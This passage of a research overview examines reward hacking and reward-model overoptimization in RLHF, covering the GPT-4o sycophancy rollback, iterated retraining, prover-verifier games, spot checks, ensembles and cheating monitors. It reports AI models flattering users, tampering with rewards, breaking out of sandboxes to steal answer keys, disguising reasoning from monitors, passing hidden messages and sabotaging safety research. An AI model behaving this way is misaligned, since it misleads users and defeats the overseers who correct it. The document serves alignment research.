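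The question-answering experiments therefore test a grader that lacks the information to judge, an extreme kind of weakness. When the grader could see the story, training against even a general model of human preferences made the policy's answers more accurate.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for people's approval can teach a model to mislead them, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of training on user feedback going wrong. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

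According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked good on its own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

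A small change in the weights on reward signals can be enough to make training favor flattery. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the main signal and 0.5 higher on user feedback. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer's total is 0.14 lower (−0.24 + 0.10). With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.02 higher (−0.18 + 0.20). These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish its weights.

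The company's checks before release mostly came out well. The model did well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, but none of them measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users and compare the results, users seemed to like it. These tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same proxy used in the new reward signal, so a model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings could be expected to do well on them.

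Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good response from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It restored the previous version and said it would:

- add sycophancy tests to its release process
- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics look good
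- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let some users try certain updates early and comment on them

A user's thumbs-up given within seconds can reflect whether a reply was pleasant, but it carries little information about whether the advice was good. Even a more intelligent user might press the same button, so the weakness in users' grading was not a lack of ability.

### Cheating that spreads beyond the training task

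A policy trained on a flawed reward can learn bad behavior that goes beyond exploiting the flaw. Anthropic's November 2025 study, *From Shortcuts to Sabotage*, examined models that learned to cheat on coding tasks of the kind the company uses to train its production models. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, learning to cheat drastically increased other unintended behavior, including deception, disruption of monitors and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so tests using only ordinary conversations could have missed it.

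One remedy that worked better is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that it is allowed to exploit the flaw. The model still cheats, but it is following instructions when it does, so training does not reward it for disobeying. Rogero notes that researchers don't understand well why this works and have found gaps in the method.

In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. They consider the model a plausible picture of what normal training might produce if Anthropic didn't work to prevent reward hacking. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked outside systems to get the answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. Yet it appeared aligned in evaluations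 without an obvious grader, and the researchers found no sign of self-preservation or research sabotage.

The checkpoint this training started from never made unauthorized attacks, which is why Qi and colleagues call reward hacking a plausible risk factor behind recent security incidents. But that checkpoint had also not had the additional reinforcement learning. A stricter comparison would give a second copy of the checkpoint the same amount of training in environments without the flaws. In both Anthropic studies, the weakness was a loophole in the task, so it makes little sense to ask whether the policy was more capable than its grader.

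A trivial reward error can spread to other settings and later models. In 2026, users noticed that ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins, especially with its "Nerdy" personality switched on. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that OpenAI compared training outputs with and without such words and found one reward signal that gave higher scores to outputs containing them. The habit then appeared outside the Nerdy setting. According to Rogero, OpenAI had also used some of the affected outputs to fine-tune new models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even without the Nerdy personality.

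All these cases leave open whether a model has learned a particular habit or has learned to aim for whatever the grader rewards. If researchers train a model to believe that its grader rewards a certain coding style and the model adopts that style, it might be trying to satisfy the grader, or it might have inferred that the user likes the style. OpenAI describes a test that separates these explanations by giving the model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards and what the user or developer wants. Rogero reports that OpenAI's model o3 strongly favored the grader in this test, increasingly so as training went on.

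Released models also cheat when asked not to. In a 2025 test by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, a model hacked its task in 80% of attempts. The rate was still 80% when the prompt included "Please do not cheat", and it was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. Results are mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites a study by the coding company Cursor, which found that they generally do, except for GPT models. He also cites ImpossibleBench, which found the same pattern, except for Claude models. *SpecBench*, as described earlier, found that more capable models cheat less.

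OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that adding a monitor of a model's written reasoning to the training reward can teach the model to disguise that reasoning while it continues reward hacking. METR investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during an evaluation, and reported that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation's scorer worked.

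### What developers' reports leave out

Developers' incident reports rarely include a control run. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update gives no results for a version trained without the thumbs-up signal, so outside readers can't tell how much of the flattery came from that signal. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and says each of the update's changes may have contributed.

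Anthropic wrote that it "could not identify a single root cause" of its models' cybersecurity incidents in 2026. But it found that biased reasoning had become less common across its released models, and suspects that newer training environments caused the decline.

Companies also decide what to disclose and when. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI first attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. Three days later it disclosed the weakened main signal and the testers' doubts. Chandna and colleagues reran training with published code, but researchers outside a company can't rerun its training to check its explanation.

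Developers can report only the problems they notice. Rogero writes that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months in 2026, at first to pass messages to each other, and that the company found out only when the system crashed. Anthropic says its pre-release testing gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its incidents revealed. It has since added tests for those behaviors, including a security challenge that has no permitted solution.

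## Retraining the reward model on the policy's new outputs

When a policy has learned to exploit a reward model, developers can ask people to judge the answers that exploit it, then train the reward model again. They usually do this in rounds:

1. Train the policy against the current reward model for a while.
2. Sample new answers from the trained policy.
3. Have labelers compare those answers.
4. Retrain the reward model with the new comparisons and return to step 1.

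In 2017, Christiano and colleagues were already having raters compare new clips while the policy learned. Policies did much worse when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start. On the video game Pong, policies trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, so rallies went on endlessly.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, credit Bai and colleagues at Anthropic with first using repeated rounds of this retraining for chatbots, in 2022. Bai's team had found that reward models were unreliable on high-scoring answers and blamed a shortage of such answers in the training data. An improved policy can supply them. According to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), developers have used repeated retraining for Claude and Meta's Llama models.

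### The predicted gain from more rounds

Gao and colleagues estimated how much the loop should help from their curve for a single round of reinforcement learning, in which the gold reward is d × (a − b × log d) and d is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose developers split a total distance d into k equal rounds. Each round covers d/k and gains

(d ÷ k) × (a − b × log(d ÷ k))

Since log(d ÷ k) equals log d − log k, the k rounds add up to

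final gold reward = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

A single round gives the same expression without the last term, so retraining adds b × d × log k.

For example, let a be 1, b be 0.3 and d be 10, which is close to where the gain from a single round peaks with these constants. One round then gains 3.1 and four rounds gain 7.3. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds 2.1 points, so going from four rounds to eight adds as much as going from one to two but takes four times as many extra rounds of labeling.

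The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round. It also assumes that distances add up, so that four rounds of 2.5 take the policy as far as one round of 10. Gao and colleagues based the second assumption on how the KL divergence grew in their runs. The formula must fail when rounds become very short, because the gain it predicts has no upper limit. In the example, it predicts a gain of 16.9 from 100 rounds. Gao and colleagues didn't know how short a round could be before the formula failed.

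More rounds of retraining don't reduce the loss from selecting for noise. Gao and colleagues interpret part of a as that loss, and the term containing a doesn't depend on k, the number of rounds. Each retrained reward model has its own noise, so each round favors answers that the new model happens to overrate. If noise accounts for a fifth of the proxy gain in each round, it accounts for a fifth of the total. This result assumes that a stays constant, but later reward models might be less noisy if developers pooled the comparisons from every round.

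With the same constants, a round that covers a distance of more than 28 leaves the policy worse than it was at the start. A round of 30 loses about 0.6 points, and four such rounds lose about 2.4.

### Four rounds against a known true reward

Gao and colleagues left multi-round experiments to others. Wolf and colleagues ran them with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters. A gold model with 7 billion parameters provided the labels, which served as ground truth. The policy was therefore larger than the reward models but much smaller than the gold model.

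In each round, the newest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model picked the better one. The researchers trained a fresh reward model on the comparisons and then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds and repeated most setups eight times.

After a single round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, policies that restarted from the original model in each round kept positive scores even at high divergence.

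Part of the improvement came from labeling new answers. A reward model trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons prevented the collapse, even though it had no more data than the first round's reward model. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. A constant-size sample of the pooled data did slightly better than the newest data alone but worse than the full pool, so the amount of data also mattered. Training on the full pool takes more compute each round.

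Reusing old reward models helped less. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging either the scores or the parameters of all the models so far did not clearly beat using the newest one. With 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores worked much better and nearly matched training on pooled data by the fourth round.

The best policies started every round from the original fine-tuned model. Policies that instead continued from where the last round ended kept the faults they had learned. They overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Their answers had also become less varied, which left later training with fewer alternatives to reinforce. Policies that started partway between the old and new policies improved steadily but still scored below those that restarted from the original model.

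The formula assumes that each round continues from the last one, and that setup failed here. But it also predicts losses when each round runs well past its peak, as these did, so continuing might work with shorter rounds. A policy that restarts loses its earlier gains and has to cover the whole distance again, so any improvement has to come from the better reward model.

Gains faded after three rounds, and a small gap between proxy and gold scores remained after four in every setup. In every round, the gap also widened again at high KL divergence, once the policy had moved beyond the answers used to train the newest reward model.

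### Retraining that makes an error worse

The loop can also fail with a perfect labeler. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show that ordinary training ignores the effect of the policy's answers on the next reward model. If an answer is overrated, labeling it will lower its score, so a policy that took the next retraining into account would value that answer less. In a simplified case, its reward would be

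score − γ × (score − true quality) × s

where s measures how strongly the reward model's score for the answer responds to training on that answer, and γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose γ × s is 0.5. An answer that scores 5 but deserves 2 is then worth 3.5, while an answer that scores 4 and deserves 4 is still worth 4. Ordinary training prefers the first answer, and the corrected version prefers the second.

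In a simulation, the policy chose a point in a 10-dimensional space and a small neural network served as the reward model. The network was trained on the true quality of the policy's recent choices. The ordinary policy approached the best point and then drifted away from it, while the corrected policy reached it. The failure was most likely when the network was too small to represent the true quality. A larger network improved the ordinary loop substantially, so accurate new labels aren't enough if the reward model can't fit them.

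They also trained a 1-billion-parameter language model for 500 rounds with best-of-8 selection. The labeler was a model of the same size, and the reward model was a small model with only its last layer trained. A 9-billion-parameter judge then compared answers to 817 questions that test truthfulness. The corrected policy won 440 comparisons against the ordinary loop and lost 256, but it had extra information because it consulted the labeler while choosing answers. A version without that access won 242, lost 201, and tied 374.

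*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang and colleagues, claims more broadly that policies and graders that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. One possible response is to update the reward model more often. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a method that makes small updates to the reward model and feeds it information from the policy.

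### Training graders on adversarial answers

In the ordinary loop, labelers see a reward model's error only after the policy happens to produce an output that exposes it. Adversarial training instead trains a model to write bad answers that the reward model accepts, then trains the reward model to reject them.

A prover-verifier game builds this retraining into the training process. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested one on school math problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and a "sneaky" prover earned reward for wrong solutions that it scored highly. The verifier then trained on both provers' solutions, and the cycle repeated.

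During training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. When people with limited time checked the solutions, their accuracy rose over training for the helpful prover's solutions and fell for the sneaky prover's. Training a model to write for a weak checker can therefore make its solutions easier for people to check, but the same training can also produce a model that fools people more often.

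The game needs problems with known correct answers, because otherwise nobody knows which prover's solutions to mark as wrong. On problems that the labeler can't solve or check, the labeler would mark the sneaky prover's most convincing wrong solutions as correct, and the verifier would learn to accept them.

### Errors that new labels can't correct

The gap between the proxy reward and the true reward has two parts:

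proxy − true = (proxy − labeler's judgment) + (labeler's judgment − true)

The first part is the reward model's error, and the second is the labeler's. Gao and colleagues' experiments contain only the first kind. They illustrate the second with an example from early work on human feedback, in which a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. The reward model had correctly learned what the labelers approved of, so the error was theirs.

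New labels correct the reward model where it disagrees with the labeler, but they can't correct the labeler's own mistakes. The table shows invented scores for three kinds of answer.

| Kind of answer | True quality | Labeler's score | Reward model before new labels | Reward model after new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Wrong, set out as a neat list | 0 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.10 |
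| Wrong but convincing | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the first round, the policy learns to write neat but wrong lists. Labelers notice the errors, and the retrained reward model gives the lists a low score. In the second round, the policy switches to convincing wrong answers. Labelers prefer these to the correct ones, so retraining on the new labels keeps their score high, and further rounds don't fix the problem.

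More labels can even make the mistake more certain. Suppose a labeler prefers the convincing wrong answer to the correct one 60% of the time. If the reward model learns from 11 such comparisons, there is about a 25% chance that most favor the correct answer. With 101 comparisons, the chance is about 2%. With unlimited data, the reward model scores the wrong answer 0.41 points higher, the gap that corresponds to a 60% preference.

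The loop therefore tends toward a policy optimized directly against the labeler. If the labeler were the 99% accurate grader from the earlier worked example, even a reward model that copied it perfectly would lead to only 25% correct answers on the easy task with λ at 100, no matter how many rounds came before. Not every labeler who makes mistakes causes this, because random slips average out, and a labeler who misjudges many answers can still give correct ones the highest scores. The loop goes wrong where the labeler consistently ranks a bad answer above a good one and the policy can write the bad one. Training can also make such answers more common. In the study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, people accepted more wrong answers after the policy had trained.

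The experiments of Wolf and colleagues can't show this failure, because their gold model is right by definition. Coste and colleagues included wrong labels, but only random ones. The favorable results with repeated rounds show that fresh labels reduce the reward model's error when the labeler is stronger than the policy, but they are weak evidence about labelers who are weaker than it.

### Ways to help the labeler

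One response is to give labelers assistance. In recursive reward modeling, proposed in 2018, developers train models to help people evaluate answers, then use those better evaluations to train more capable models. Gao and colleagues describe it as a way to reduce labeler error, subject to some theoretical limits. But if the assisting models learn from the same weak labelers, they may learn the same mistakes.

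One simple way to assist labelers is to have a model point out flaws before they decide. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. Critiques can therefore correct errors that more rounds of ordinary labeling would repeat. However, the paper also found signs that large models can detect flaws they don't mention. If the policy writes the critiques and is rewarded when its outputs score highly, it also has an incentive to leave out important flaws.

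Debate, which reduced reward hacking in the Gemini experiment, rewards one copy of the model for exposing hidden problems in the other's output. It helps only if true objections persuade the judge more than false ones.

A strong reward model might also become more accurate than its labels, which is the aim of weak-to-strong training. To do so, this student model would have to reject the labeler's mistakes on the answers that the policy has learned to write. Earlier experiments give little reason for confidence, since students gained only a little on preferences and tended to copy errors that followed a simple rule. Each round of retraining also adds weak labels, which bring the student closer to imitating its supervisor. Pooling the labels from every round worked best with an accurate labeler, but with a weak one it could give the student more chances to learn the labeler's mistakes.

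If a better judge exists but costs too much to use on every answer, developers can have it check a random sample. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tried this with a policy and a proxy reward model built from the same 1.7-billion-parameter model. Two 8-billion-parameter reward models served as the better judge and supplied the gold score. Most answers received the proxy score as their reward. Checked answers received the gold score instead, minus a penalty if the proxy had overrated them by more than a set amount.

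The researchers varied how often they checked answers while keeping the average fine the same. For example, checking 2% of answers with a fine multiplier of 50 gives the same average fine as checking 20% with a multiplier of 5. Separate judges then compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's.

| Checks during training | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|
| None | 66.6% |
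| 2% of answers, multiplier 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% of answers, multiplier 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent checks with small penalties worked better than rare checks with large ones. One likely reason is that a rare, large penalty makes a few answers dominate a training update. Checking 5% of answers without any penalty gave 68.0%, so the penalties mattered as well as the better scores.

They also tried checking only suspicious answers, meaning those the training grader scored much higher than a second grader did. This gave a win rate of 73.1%, but the policy's changing answers triggered more checks than planned, 8.2% instead of 5%. Per check, random and targeted checks improved the policy by about the same amount. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold for a targeted check, which might mean that the policy was learning to avoid these checks, but the difference from random checks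 was within the margin of error.

### Ensembles of reward models

Some remedies need no new labels, such as an ensemble of reward models that gives a low reward to answers on which the models disagree. Suppose five models give a bad answer 3.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, while all five give a good answer 0.8. The bad answer has the higher average, 0.96, so one faulty model is enough to mislead a policy trained on the average. Using the lowest of the five scores as the reward gives the good answer 0.8 and the bad answer 0.3.

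Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of proxy reward models in best-of-n sampling, with proxies much smaller than the policy. With noisy labels, choosing responses by the ensemble's average score led to overoptimization. Choosing by its lowest score, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement, did not, even with 12,500 samples per prompt. Ensembles improved the final gold score by roughly 75% with noisy labels and 30% with clean ones. They still helped when the proxies had 1.3 billion parameters, almost as many as the policy.

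These models differed only in the random starting values of their last layer and the order of their training data. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether that is enough variety. The team pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, mostly on human preferences. The policy for the summarization tasks had 770 million parameters, so some reward models were smaller than the policy and others were larger.

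All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they scored optimized answers differently. Two models with different pretraining picked a different best answer from the same 16 more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining agreed more, including on answers that models with different pretraining scored lower. Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining therefore worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single reward models.

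Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and chat assistants overused stock formats. Every reward model in the ensemble had the same weakness in these cases, so there was no disagreement to penalize.

Taking the lowest score isn't always safe either. Eisenstein and colleagues found that it worked worse than taking the average, the median, or the average minus the standard deviation. Training determines only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so one model might score every answer to a prompt three points lower than the others. The minimum would then always come from that model. The researchers removed this problem by adding a term that keeps the sum of the scores for each pair of answers close to zero.

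In Wang and colleagues' experiments on checks, taking the lower of two scores did worse than no remedy. The two reward models came from different model families but learned from the same comparisons. The policy's win rate was 61.4%, compared with 66.6% when it trained against one of them alone, and its answers grew to 728 tokens. One possible reason is that neither reward model could verify facts. In at least 97% of tests, policies trained against the Qwen-based reward model made up details about things that didn't exist, although the original models already did so in 83% to 95%. Policies trained against the Llama-based one often avoided the question and explained how to look up the answer.

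An ensemble can detect only the first part of the gap, the reward model's error. If all five models are trained on the same labels and the labeler consistently prefers convincing wrong answers, all five give those answers high scores. The scores vary little between models, so the penalty is small.

### Penalties from a second grader

A second grader can help more if it checks for something different from the first. The research project *Steering RL Training* trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed checker, which let the model replace the function that ran the tests with its own version. The model did this in 0.09% of answers before training. Without a remedy, it learned the trick within about 100 steps in every training run, and the trained models used it in 79% of test answers.

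The researchers added a monitor that flagged suspected cheating, and subtracted a penalty as large as the reward for a correct solution. They ran each setup three times. With a perfect monitor, cheating stayed near zero, and the policy solved more problems than one trained without the flaw. A probe of the model's activations was right about 80% of the time during training and still kept cheating at 0%. A Claude Haiku 4.5 judge, which is more capable than the policy, was right only about half the time but flagged 85% to 95% of the cheating. It also protected against cheating, but penalized a lot of honest code, and the policy became worse at programming.

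Accuracy alone didn't predict whether a monitor would work. Monitors made by flipping 10% of the perfect monitor's verdicts were more accurate than the probe, but the policy still learned to cheat in one of the three runs that used them. The size of the penalty partly explains this. If cheating earns 1 point and the monitor catches 90% of it, a penalty of 1 still leaves an average reward of 0.1, which is more than an honest wrong answer gets if it earns nothing. A penalty of 3 would lower the average for cheating to −1.7, but it would also increase the penalty for each false accusation.

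Removing flagged answers from training reduced programming ability slightly less than penalizing them did, but it failed more often. Cheating exceeded 20% in four runs with removal and in one run with penalties. When many answers were removed, the few cheating answers that were not flagged had more influence on each update.

The policy may also learn to fool the monitor. In the runs where cheating took hold, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points over the course of training. In one of them, the policy's answers became much longer, and the judge was less accurate on long answers. There were too few of these runs to tell whether the policy had adapted to the monitor.

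This kind of monitor works because its designers can describe the cheating. Replacing the test function leaves visible evidence in the code, so a judge can recognize it without solving the problem. A convincing wrong answer may contain no such evidence, and a weak labeler would not be able to tell another grader what to look for.
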